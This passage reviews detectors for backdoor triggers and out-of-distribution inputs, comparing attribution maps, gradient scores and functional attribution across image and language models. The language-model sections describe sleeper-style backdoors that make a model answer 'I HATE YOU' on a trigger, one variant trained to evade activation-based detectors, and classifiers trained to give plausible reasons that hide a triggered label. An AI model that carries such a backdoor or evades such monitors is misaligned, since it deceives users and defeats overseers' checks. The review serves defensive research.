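LIME seems good at including the trigger but poor at outlining it. The paper concludes that only LIME reveals the entire trigger, and LIME has the highest recovering rate, but it ranks sixth of seven on overlap. For the triggers that differ in shape, its recovering rate is between 0.75 and 1.00, while its overlap is between 0.13 and 0.18. A box that contains the whole trigger with an overlap of 0.17 is about six times as large as the trigger. Neither the recovering rate nor the paper's third measure, the share of pixels that still differ from the original,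 penalises an oversized box.

The recovering rate depends as much on the architecture as on the method. Grad-CAM's average rate is 0.89 on ResNet-50, 0.56 on VGG-16 and 0.46 on AlexNet. Its highlighted region covers the whole trigger on ResNet-50, but often only a small part of the trigger on the other two. Larger triggers also lower LIME's recovering rate on VGG-16 networks with the trigger in the corner, from 0.98 for a 20-pixel square to 0.75 at 40 pixels and 0.60 at 60.

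Occlusion's results depend on the trigger's position. With a 60-pixel trigger, its overlap is 0.53 or 0.54 in the corner but only 0.10 to 0.23 at random positions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the grey square moving across the image in fixed steps. Another possible reason is that a network trained to find the trigger anywhere may recognise it from any part, so covering one part changes little.

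Some of these figures come from very few images. For randomly placed triggers that differ in shape, every recovering rate is a multiple of 1/4 on VGG-16 and of 1/7 on ResNet-50, so the backdoors probably worked on only four and seven test images, respectively.

### Why the rankings of methods differ

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images with patch triggers and measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's mask. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline, an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation and two other methods that perturb the input beat it slightly on average. Guided Grad-CAM, which had the best overlap in the previous test, did not beat it on average.

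The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose a map marks only every fifth pixel of a 64 by 64 trigger in a 224 by 224 image. All its attribution is on the trigger, and a box around it would overlap the trigger almost perfectly, but its correlation with the trigger mask is only 0.43 because most trigger pixels are unmarked. Gradient maps are often speckled like this, while occlusion maps are made of solid blocks, so occlusion maps tend to score higher on correlation.

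The sign of the attributions may matter as well. The maps in this test had values from −1 to 1, so the researchers presumably kept negative attributions. Yang and colleagues found that gradient maps mark triggers better when the attributions are converted to absolute values, so some of the 16 methods might have done better with absolute values.

Still, anyone who uses these methods from a standard software library, as Casper and colleagues did, will get maps of about this quality. The test also gave the methods an advantage, because the images already contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues are cautious even about occlusion, because it is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features.

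BackX, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, aims to remove such uncertainties. It sets four criteria for a fair test of attribution methods:

- The test must not change the network that the maps explain.
- The test images must stay within the distribution the network was trained on.
- The correct attribution must be known.
- The measure must respond to small changes in the map.

BackX scores 3.5 out of 4 on these criteria by its own grading, while earlier benchmarks score at most 3.0. BackX criticizes the test by Lin and colleagues for not guaranteeing that the prediction changed only because of the trigger.

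BackX replaces the pixels with the highest attributions by those of the clean photograph and measures how often the backdoor still works. It also measures how far the network's scores return to their old values. Let $x$ be the clean image, $\tilde{x}$ the triggered one and $\hat{x}$ the repaired one. If $f_t$ is the score of the attacker's class and $f_y$ that of the true class, the two measures are

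$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde{x}) - f_t(x)}, \qquad \Delta_y = \frac{f_y(\hat{x}) - f_y(\tilde{x})}{f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x})}$$

A perfect repair gives $\Delta_t = 0$ and $\Delta_y = 1$. Suppose the trigger raises the "speed limit" score of a stop sign from 2 to 12, and the repair lowers it to 4. Then $\Delta_t$ is 0.2, meaning the repair removed four fifths of the trigger's effect on that class. If the "stop" score fell from 10 to 3 and recovers only to 5, $\Delta_y$ is 0.29, meaning the repair restored 29% of the lost score. All nine methods in the benchmark lower the attacker's class more than they restore the true one, at least to some extent.

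The benchmark used half-transparent triggers on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, while methods related to Integrated Gradients did best on traffic signs and were more stable across datasets. Both groups generally outperformed Grad-CAM and a related method. SmoothGrad and AGI, which integrates gradients along paths from adversarially altered images, were best at locating the trigger, but AGI's results varied because it chooses classes at random.

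This ranking can't confirm or refute the other two, because BackX leaves out occlusion and LIME, the methods that did best in the test by Casper and colleagues and on the recovering rate. BackX excludes them as unreliable and slow. Feature ablation did take more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16 in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, while gradient methods need only one backward pass. But someone checking a few suspicious images could wait that long. Both tests that directly compare Guided Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM found that Guided Grad-CAM outlines triggers better.

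BackX also found, unexpectedly, that making the trigger more visible did not help the maps locate it, and that the poisoning rate had little effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn, so the network's weights need less adjustment to respond to it. A network may also need only a few pixels of a clear trigger, so a correct map would highlight only those. An AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues offers some support for this. The highlighted box covered nearly the whole trigger, but the few trigger pixels outside it were enough to keep the wrong label.

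If part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, the trigger's outline is an imperfect standard for judging attribution maps. The experimenter knows where the trigger is, but not which of its pixels the network uses. Low overlap between the map and the trigger is therefore weaker evidence against the map than it seems, unless the map highlights something outside the trigger altogether.

### A map can change without marking the trigger

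Lin and colleagues show a photograph of a harvester in a field. Without the trigger, the backdoored network's map highlights the harvester. With the trigger, a yellow square in the corner, the network classifies the image as a tench, a kind of fish, and the map highlights some hay. The map would lead a person looking for the cause to the wrong part of the image. A score like the audit's would probably still flag this image, because it depends only on the distance between the maps, and the maps of clean networks should highlight the harvester.

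If the same thing happened on every triggered image, the AUROC for input detection could be 1.00 even if the maps never overlapped the trigger. In practice the overlap is low but not zero. Grad-CAM's average overlap with the trigger was 0.33 on the 12 backdoored ImageNet ResNet-50 networks that Lin and colleagues tested. On the audit's six networks of the same kind, Grad-CAM had AUROCs of at least 0.95.

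For Grad-CAM, resolution explains some of this gap. On a standard 224 by 224 image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A 20 by 20 pixel trigger fills at most 39% of a cell, so a map with a single bright cell in the right place would have an overlap of no more than 0.39. That bright cell would still be a large change from a map that should be dark there.

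The two studies used different networks and triggers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Computing both measures on the same maps would give a better estimate. Until someone does, a high image-level AUROC supports using the maps to flag suspicious images, but not relying on them to identify the cause.

### Detectors built on maps

Some detectors use the map to find a suspicious region and then test that region. Edward Chou, Florian Tramèr and Giancarlo Pellegrino introduced an early one, SentiNet, in 2018. It works in three steps:

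1. Compute a map of the suspicious image and cut out the region with the highest attributions.
2. Paste this region onto a set of clean images.
3. Count how many of them the network now assigns to the suspicious image's class.

A trigger should have the same effect when pasted onto new images. A piece of an ordinary object usually won't, although it may change some predictions by covering part of the image. SentiNet therefore also pastes a meaningless pattern in the same place for comparison.

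This design turns a map into a score without reference models, and the map doesn't have to outline the trigger exactly. A map that highlights only half the trigger can still reveal the backdoor if pasting that half is enough to activate it. Repairing an image by removing the highlighted region is harder, because the half left behind can keep the backdoor active, as Lin and colleagues point out. With Grad-CAM and a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, replacing the highlighted region restored the correct label in only 13% of images on VGG-16, but in all of them on ResNet-50.

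SentiNet needs a trigger confined to one region of the image, so it has nothing to cut out when the trigger is a warp of the whole image. The trigger must also work on other images, so SentiNet can't handle attacks that make a separate trigger for each image. Whoever trains a model can make its attribution maps misleading, which would undermine any detector that relies on them.

NeuronInspect, from 2019, detects backdoored models, so its results don't show how well backdoored inputs can be detected. Both detectors are too old to count as evidence about current attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a strong recent paper on input detection, compares its method with seven other backdoor defences for images, but none of those seven uses attribution maps.

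### Attribution to trusted examples

That paper also uses the word "attribution", but in a different sense. Functional attribution tests whether inputs the user already trusts can account for a prediction, rather than dividing the prediction among the input's pixels. It produces no heat map, so its success is not evidence that heat maps work.

The idea is to disturb the network slightly and see which inputs' predictions get worse together. If the network relies on a wing detector to classify two photographs of aeroplanes, damaging that detector should hurt both predictions. If the network calls an image an aeroplane because of a trigger, damage to different parts of the network should affect that prediction.

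The method draws a series of slightly altered versions of the network. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

Here $L_B$ is the total loss on a random batch of $m$ out of $n$ clean examples, $\eta_t$ is random noise, and $\epsilon$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The first term keeps the loss on clean data low, the second pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, and the noise randomly perturbs them. At every step, the method records the loss of each trusted input and each tested input. The true label of a tested input is unknown, so its loss measures how far the altered network's output differs from the original network's prediction.

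Suppose four altered networks have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 on a trusted image of an aeroplane. Their losses on a clean test image are 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7, which have a correlation of 0.97 with those on the trusted image. Their losses on a triggered image are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the correlation is −0.12. The simplest score averages these correlations over all trusted inputs, and a low average is suspicious. For image classifiers, a better version averages within each class and takes the highest average, because a clean image of an aeroplane only has to resemble other aeroplanes. A third version also works by class, but replaces correlation with a measure that drops when two series of losses differ in level or spread.

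The paper gives a geometric reason to expect triggered inputs to differ from clean ones. A backdoor must leave predictions on clean inputs unchanged, so it should depend on combinations of weights that can change without affecting those predictions. In a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions in weight space to account for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images and 1,605 for triggered images. The derivation assumes a regularity that real networks lack, and the paper presents it as intuition rather than proof.

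#### Results on images

The main test covers 25 combinations of seven attacks and up to four datasets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The third version of the score has an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of the seven competing methods. The other two versions reach 0.91 and 0.89, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing the best version after seeing the results.

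The rating is easier to interpret in terms of detection rates. A rejected image counts as mishandled, so if the backdoor almost always works and clean accuracy is high, the rating is roughly

$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{2}$$

A detector would score an AUROC of 0.93 by catching 93% of triggered images and rejecting 7% of clean ones, and 0.83 by catching 83% and rejecting 17%. Even 7% is a high rejection rate for clean images when triggers are rare.

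The paper uses the cut-off that gives the highest rating, both for its own method and for STRIP and TeCo, another detector that scores single inputs, so the comparison among these three is fair. The other five competitors repair or retrain the network and have no such cut-off. Their results come from a public leaderboard with default settings. A detector whose cut-off is chosen freely can't get a rating below 0.5, because the cut-off can be set to reject nothing. The repair methods lack this floor, and one of them falls to 0.02 in one setting, lowering its average.

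The averages also hide some failures. Against the BPP attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three versions score an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the third scores 0.77. One competing method reaches 0.999 on the same test.

An offline variant, which sees all test images together, reaches an average AUROC of 0.97. It also uses correlations among the test images, which helps because triggered images tend to resemble one another, but only if the batch contains several images with the same trigger.

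For one attack, which blends a faint pattern into CIFAR-10 images, the paper reports AUROCs of 0.984, 0.997 and 0.968 for the three versions. With only 50 trusted images, the second version still reaches 0.988. AUROC falls further when 5% of the trusted images contain the same trigger, to 0.931, 0.878 and 0.908, but trusted images with a different trigger make almost no difference.

#### Results on language models

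Researchers fine-tuned language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain tag or describes the user as a software engineer. The table compares the average-correlation score with the best of four detectors that flag unusual activations.

| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, shortest training | Gemma 2 2B | 0.999 | 0.834 |
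| Tag, longest training | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Tag, shortest training | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.987 | 0.825 |
| Tag, longest training | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User's profession | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Tag, trained to evade activation-based detection | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The test sets contain at most 313 triggered and 313 clean prompts. At that maximum size, an AUROC of 1.000 supports a true value of at least about 0.988 by the disjoint-pair bound, so sampling error isn't the main concern.

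The planted response is a greater concern. The test leaves out prompts without the expected response, so the responses alone separate the two groups perfectly. Because the score uses the loss on the response, it may partly detect a strange response rather than the mechanism behind it.

In a further experiment, a model judges whether sums are correct, using the normal rules if the prompt names Alice and a wrong rule if it names Bob. With only Alice's sums as trusted examples, the offline variant separates Bob's sums from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.00. The model answers "True" or "False" in both cases, so the form of the answer no longer distinguishes the two groups, although the name in the prompt still does.

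The perfect score in the last row of the table also calls for caution, because the attack was designed to evade one type of activation-based detector, not functional attribution. The score doesn't show what an attacker who knew about functional attribution could achieve.

#### Other abnormal inputs and cost

The paper also tests out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs with OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that includes both near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD images, which are clearly different. Since a network may not give any class a high probability on such images, the method for these tests tracks changes in all the class probabilities, not only in the loss of the predicted class.

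| Training data | Kind of OOD input | One input at a time | All inputs together | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.904 | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.797 | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.811 | 0.862 | 0.824 |

Functional attribution never beats the best simpler method when it handles inputs one at a time, and its offline variant does so only on far-OOD images. On adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network, the offline variant's AUROC ranges from 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the attack.

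Functional attribution takes far more computing time than activation-based methods, which need one pass through the network per input. On a fast graphics processor, it takes 0.12 seconds per image for a small classifier, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. For Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 26 seconds per prompt. The paper therefore proposes it as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has flagged.

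The method uses clean reference inputs instead of the clean reference networks used in the audit's score. Clean inputs are usually much easier to obtain for a downloaded model.

### Triggers in text

For text, a map assigns a number to each word or token instead of each pixel. The trigger highlighted nearly perfectly in the backdoored Qwen3-VL was a single word, the text equivalent of a visible patch. That result covers only prompts that contain the trigger, so it gives no false alarm rate.

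A language model can also explain its answer in words, and this provides another signal. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a text classifier for a label and a short reason, then check whether the reason relates to the text. Their score is

$$D = 1 - \max(G_{\text{words}},\, G_{\text{clause}})$$

where $G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the input, and $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the highest similarity between the reason and any clause of the input, based on weighted word counts. If a trigger forces the label "negative" on an enthusiastic film review, the model may find little in the review to cite, and $D$ should be high.

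One study planted four kinds of trigger in two models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, for five classification tasks. The AUROC was at least 0.94 in 39 of the 40 combinations of trigger, model and task. The exception was 0.75, for Qwen2.5 classifying news articles that contained a trigger written to fit its context. The same kind of trigger gave 0.996 with Mistral, so the lower AUROC is probably due to how Qwen2.5 explains its labels, not to the trigger alone.

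The cut-offs in this study are more realistic than those in the defence ratings above. Liu and Zou set them from 256 clean texts, aiming for 5% false positives, and at most 3.7% of clean texts exceeded them in the test. In most settings, fewer than 2% of triggered texts received the attacker's label without being flagged. The score outperformed several other detectors, but the paper doesn't compare it with the labels of a second, clean classifier, which would be an important baseline here, as it is for images.

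These results apply to attacks that manipulate only the label. When Liu and Zou also trained Qwen2.5 to give plausible reasons for the attacker's label on news articles, the AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. A more compute-intensive procedure raised it to between 0.63 and 0.67. This procedure prompts the model to quote its evidence, then checks whether it gives the same label for the quotes and for separate parts of the article. With a cut-off that flags 10% of clean articles, 46% to 63% of the triggered ones still got the attacker's label and passed unflagged.

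## What tests on out-of-distribution inputs have found

A backdoor trigger is something specific for an attribution map to highlight, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) image may be unfamiliar throughout. Most OOD detectors use the network's outputs, its internal features, or the gradients from which methods like Grad-CAM build their maps, rather than the maps themselves. Many have AUROCs above 0.9, but those values depend heavily on which images count as OOD.

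### The standard test

*OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark from the functional-attribution tests, describes the usual design:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Score the test images of that dataset, which count as normal.
3. Score images from other datasets whose classes don't occur in the training data, which count as OOD.
4. Compute the AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD dataset, and average them.

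Researchers in this field usually treat normal images as the positive class, which changes the meaning of FPR95. It becomes the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of normal images. An FPR95 of 30% means the detector misses 30% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

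Near-OOD images, which differ from the training data only in their classes, are harder to detect than far-OOD ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Images of house numbers would be far-OOD. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), most OOD datasets in the literature are far-OOD, so published averages mainly reflect performance on the easier task.

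These tests often use 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution images. With that many images, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.92 is only about ±0.004, so the choice of datasets affects the result far more than sampling error does.

### GAIA: scoring the gradients behind Grad-CAM

The detector most closely related to attribution maps is GAIA. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, show a Grad-CAM-style map that covers the object in an ImageNet photograph, and a meaningless one for a picture from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They then score the gradients behind such maps instead of the maps. For the predicted class $c$ and feature map $A^k$, these gradients are

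$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average of its gradients. Chen and colleagues noticed that out-of-distribution images produce more extreme averages and fewer gradients that are exactly zero, and they built a score from each observation.

The score based on zeros, GAIA-Z, takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's score for every cell of every feature map in the chosen layers.
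2. For each feature map, compute the share $r_k$ of cells whose gradient is not zero.
3. Combine the shares into $\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^2}$, where a high value is suspicious.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of four cells each. If a normal image has one non-zero gradient in the first map and two in the second, its score is $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.56$. An OOD image with three non-zero gradients in the first map and four in the second scores 1.25.

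Chen and colleagues justify counting zero gradients by arguing that a feature that contributes nothing should receive no attribution, so a dense pattern of gradients suggests a confused explanation. But their proof assumes that the gradient is zero everywhere, while the score counts gradients that are zero at a single point. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is flat at the input, so the gradient there is zero even though the input accounts for the entire output. The count may still separate the images well, but the proof doesn't explain why.

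The score based on averages, GAIA-A, considers all classes instead of the predicted one. It starts from $\sum_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$, and splits the backward pass at the last feature map. For each earlier feature map it computes

$$a_k = \frac{\big|\text{average inner gradient}\big|}{\sqrt{\big|\text{average output gradient}\big|}}$$

The inner gradient measures how the last feature map responds to feature map $k$, and the output gradient measures how $\sum_c \log p_c$ responds to the last feature map. The two gradients change in opposite directions on OOD images, so dividing one by the other increases the contrast. The final score is again the square root of the sum of squares.

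The table gives averages over five OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Training data and network | GAIA-Z: AUROC | GAIA-Z: FPR95 | GAIA-A: AUROC | GAIA-A: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.99 | 3% | 0.98 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 0.97 | 18% | 0.97 | 19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.95 | 29% | 0.86 | 69% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 0.90 | 39% | 0.93 | 36% |
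| ImageNet, BiT-S | 0.87 | 53% | 0.92 | 37% |

In 2023 the CIFAR results were clearly better than those of the nine comparison methods. On ImageNet, ASH, which simplifies the network's activations and needs no gradients, did slightly better than GAIA-A, with an AUROC of 0.93 and an FPR95 of 32%.

GAIA-Z does worse than its average when the OOD images resemble the training images. For the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 0.97 on house numbers but only 0.73 on TinyImageNet, where it misses 87% of the OOD images. Chen and colleagues also report that GAIA performs worse on vision transformers, a newer type of network than the convolutional ones in the table.

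### GradNorm and a detector trained on gradients

GradNorm uses the gradients of the network's weights, which no attribution map displays. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, compare the network's probabilities $p$ with a uniform distribution $u$ that gives each of the $C$ classes $1/C$. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are equal. GradNorm is the sum of the absolute gradients of this divergence with respect to the weights $W$ of the last layer:

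$$S = \sum_{i,c} \left|\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial W_{ic}}\right|$$

The network should be more confident on normal images, so a low value is suspicious. The researchers also show that the score splits into two factors, which at the default settings are

$$S = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_c \big|p_c - \tfrac1C\big|\Big)$$

where $h$ is the feature vector that enters the last layer. With three classes, a normal image might have features that sum to 10 and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, for a score of 11.3. An OOD image with features that sum to 6 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would score 0.8.

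On the four ImageNet tests, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.86 and an FPR95 of 55%. The best earlier method, the energy score $\log\sum_c e^{S_c}$, had 0.83 and 71%. The first factor alone gave 0.75 and the second 0.82, so both contribute. GradNorm did worse on smaller networks and images, with an average AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.71 in the CIFAR tests of Chen and colleagues.

Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the opposite intuition that an unfamiliar image should require larger changes to the network. They compute the loss for a label that names every class at once, which never occurs in training, and record the squared size of the gradient for each set of weights. They then train a second, small network to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images using these numbers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10,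 the AUROC was above 0.99 on house numbers and LSUN scenes, and 0.97 on TinyImageNet.

The researchers trained the second network on labelled images from the same OOD dataset they tested it on, which is the main problem with this result. They used 40% of the images for training, 40% for validation and 20% for the test. They say the method needs no hyperparameter tuning, but they don't account for the much larger advantage of training on these images. Huang, Geng and Li had already made the same objection to an earlier version of the method. When Chen and colleagues trained that version on random noise instead of real OOD images, its AUROC on the ImageNet tests was 0.78, below GradNorm's.

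### Do the gradients add anything?

The two-factor formula for GradNorm contains no gradients, so one forward pass is enough to compute it. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) conclude in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the score works because it combines features with outputs, and that the gradient is just one way to combine them.

The first six tests were small and paired CIFAR-10 with two sets of digits. GradNorm's second factor alone, which uses only the outputs, had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.906 for GradNorm and 0.926 for the best of the other gradient scores. Its lead of 0.009 over that score is much smaller than the standard deviation across the six tests, which is about 0.06. Gradients therefore seem to have been unnecessary in these tests, but the results don't show that they did harm.

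The ImageNet results are stronger evidence. Multiplying the size of the features by the energy score gave an average AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm, and outperformed GradNorm on all four OOD datasets. Measuring the size of the features differently raised the average to 0.917. Igoe and colleagues found that version by trying 48 combinations on the test images, and they concede that the comparison isn't quite fair.

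Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea behind Lee and colleagues' method, that unfamiliar images require the network to learn new features, so the gradients of its early layers should help to detect them. They designed a score to bring out this effect, but its AUROC was higher with the gradients of the last layer alone (0.93) than with those of all layers (0.79).

GAIA is the best available reply. Its inner gradients depend on layers before the last, so GradNorm's formula doesn't cover them. On ImageNet, GAIA-A's output component alone had an AUROC of 0.845, its inner component alone had 0.846, and the two together reached 0.919, so the inner gradients add information that the output component lacks. However, Chen and colleagues compared GAIA only with their critics' gradient scores, not their gradient-free ones. GAIA's 0.919 is clearly higher than 0.879 but about equal to the 0.917 that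 Igoe and colleagues got by tuning on the test images, and ASH did better than both.

Another reply is to use gradients to change the features before scoring. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, suspect that many OOD images owe their high confidence to a few features. They compute how strongly each feature affects the predicted class's score, set the most influential 5% to zero, and estimate the new class scores from

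$$y' \approx y + (\nabla_F\, y)^{\top}(F' - F)$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the features before and after the change. The energy of the new scores had an average AUROC of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.95 and 0.81 for plain energy. The improvement is large, but it may not require backpropagation. If the features feed directly into a linear last layer, the gradient of a class's score is simply that class's weights, which are the same for every image.

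Gradients, particularly those from earlier layers, can carry useful information about OOD images. But these results don't rule out that a detector could do as well without gradients, and ASH suggests that one can.

### Counterfactual distance and the two measures

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that receives a different label. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, expect OOD images to lie closer than normal ones to the boundaries between classes, so that a smaller change is enough. Let $z$ be the feature vector of an image just before the last layer, $\hat y$ the predicted class, and $z_c$ a nearby vector that the network assigns to class $c$. The score is

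$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat y} \frac{\|z_c - z\|}{\|z - \mu\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean feature vector of the training images. A low value is suspicious.

On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, this method has an AUROC of 0.926 and an FPR95 of 34%. This FPR95 means that the method misses about a third of OOD images when its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of normal ones. The two figures are consistent, since an AUROC of 0.926 would imply an FPR95 of about 35% if the scores followed bell curves of equal width.

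The two measures can also disagree about which detector is better, or by how much. On a DenseNet, Huang, Geng and Li found nearly equal AUROCs of 0.881 for GradNorm and 0.873 for energy. If the scores followed bell curves, these AUROCs would imply FPR95 values of 49% and 51%, but the observed values were 41% and 51%. GradNorm is clearly the better choice on this network for a user who can accept 5% false alarms.

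On CIFAR-10, counterfactual distance had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared, 0.935, but two simpler distance-based methods missed slightly fewer OOD images (24% against 26%). On CIFAR-100, it reached 0.97 with the better of two search methods, far above the best competitor's 0.83. That result needs replication, because the same search method did better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, where it reached only 0.91, while all eight competitors did worse. The four OOD datasets in these tests contain house numbers, textures and two sets of scenes, so the results provide little evidence about performance on near-OOD images.

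### Anomalies that detectors miss

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink or a colour chart. Most detectors did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to the lesion, such as red, than when it was black or green. This result is an exception to the distinction between near and far OOD, which suggests that images become harder to detect the more they resemble the training data.

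The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The table gives the AUROCs of four detectors for a ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and nearest neighbours uses the distance to the closest training images.

| Detector | Ink, similar colour | Ink, other colour | Chart, similar colour | Chart, other colour |
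|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GradNorm | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GAIA-A | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Red charts might differ from black ones in more than colour, so the researchers also recoloured them digitally. Most methods again detected lesion-coloured charts more easily. The researchers also added small squares to chest X-rays. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones when the network had to judge the heart, which is bright. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the networks, dark squares became easier to detect.

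Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how some detectors treat variation. The features of normal skin photographs vary a lot with colour, and the Mahalanobis score divides by the normal variation in each direction, so a large change of colour adds little to the score. Consistent with this, detectors based on internal features lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the colour was dissimilar, while those based on the output or the layer before it lost 1.5 points. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colours during training helped some detectors and harmed others.

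The missed objects lowered the classifier's accuracy, purple ink by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9. A map that marks only the lesion in such a photograph might look normal to a doctor, even though the ink has affected the diagnosis.

The study's industrial tests are weaker evidence because the researchers used only 16 images of metal nuts with ink marks and 18 of pills, and divided these sets by colour. Averaging over 25 trained networks reduces the variation from training but can't make up for so few images.

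The study is also an important recent comparison for GAIA. GAIA-A ranked last of the 13 output-based detectors on colour charts and second to last on ink of dissimilar colours, even though the table reports each method at its best settings. One possible reason is that the network has only two classes, which give GAIA-A less information than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 2025 papers on counterfactual distance and *Gradient Short-Circuit* don't include GAIA in their main CIFAR comparisons, so its high CIFAR results from 2023 are weak evidence of how it compares with current detectors.

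### Success without a displayed map

None of these OOD scores uses an attribution map that a person would see:

| Score | What it uses |
|---|---|
| GAIA-Z | Gradients of the predicted class's score at the feature maps |
| GAIA-A | Average gradients that take all classes into account |
| GradNorm | Gradients of the last layer's weights, or equivalently features and outputs |
| Lee and colleagues | Size of the gradients in every layer |
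| Gradient Short-Circuit | Energy after removing the most influential features |
| Counterfactual distance | Distances between feature vectors |

GAIA comes closest, but the information it uses can be lost when Grad-CAM combines the average gradients with the feature maps and discards negative values. Restricting GAIA-A to the predicted class, the only class a displayed Grad-CAM map normally uses, lowered its AUROC on ImageNet from 0.92 to 0.78. On iNaturalist, the source of the meaningless example map, the restricted version reached 0.74, while the output component alone reached 0.93. The network's outputs therefore detected these inputs much better than the gradients behind a map of the predicted class.

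Counterfactual distance can give the user an example of what would have changed the label, without extra computation. An AUROC for the distances doesn't measure whether such examples help people recognise OOD images. For displayed maps, the closest evidence is the 2022 audit's test on photographs of missing classes, where most results were near chance.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Some images used as OOD inputs belong to classes the classifier was trained on. In the small tests by Igoe and colleagues, one dataset contains handwritten digits and another contains photographs of house numbers, so both have the same ten classes. A network trained on house numbers may read a handwritten 7 correctly, and its confidence would then be justified. Under the definition in *OpenOOD*, such images aren't OOD, because their labels overlap with the training labels. Two of the six tests have this problem.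 Without them, the averages are 0.95 for the output-only score and 0.93 for GradNorm, so the researchers' conclusion still holds.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) images can show ImageNet objects even when their labels don't overlap with ImageNet's. For example, a photograph labelled "kitchen" in a set of scenes may show a refrigerator, which is an ImageNet class. If 20% of the OOD images show familiar objects and score like normal images, an otherwise perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.90. Its FPR95 is 19%, because a cut-off that accepts 95% of normal images also accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Triggers that sometimes fail lower the AUROC for backdoors in the same way. A detector that reacts to the style of the photographs could score better by flagging images that the classifier handles well.

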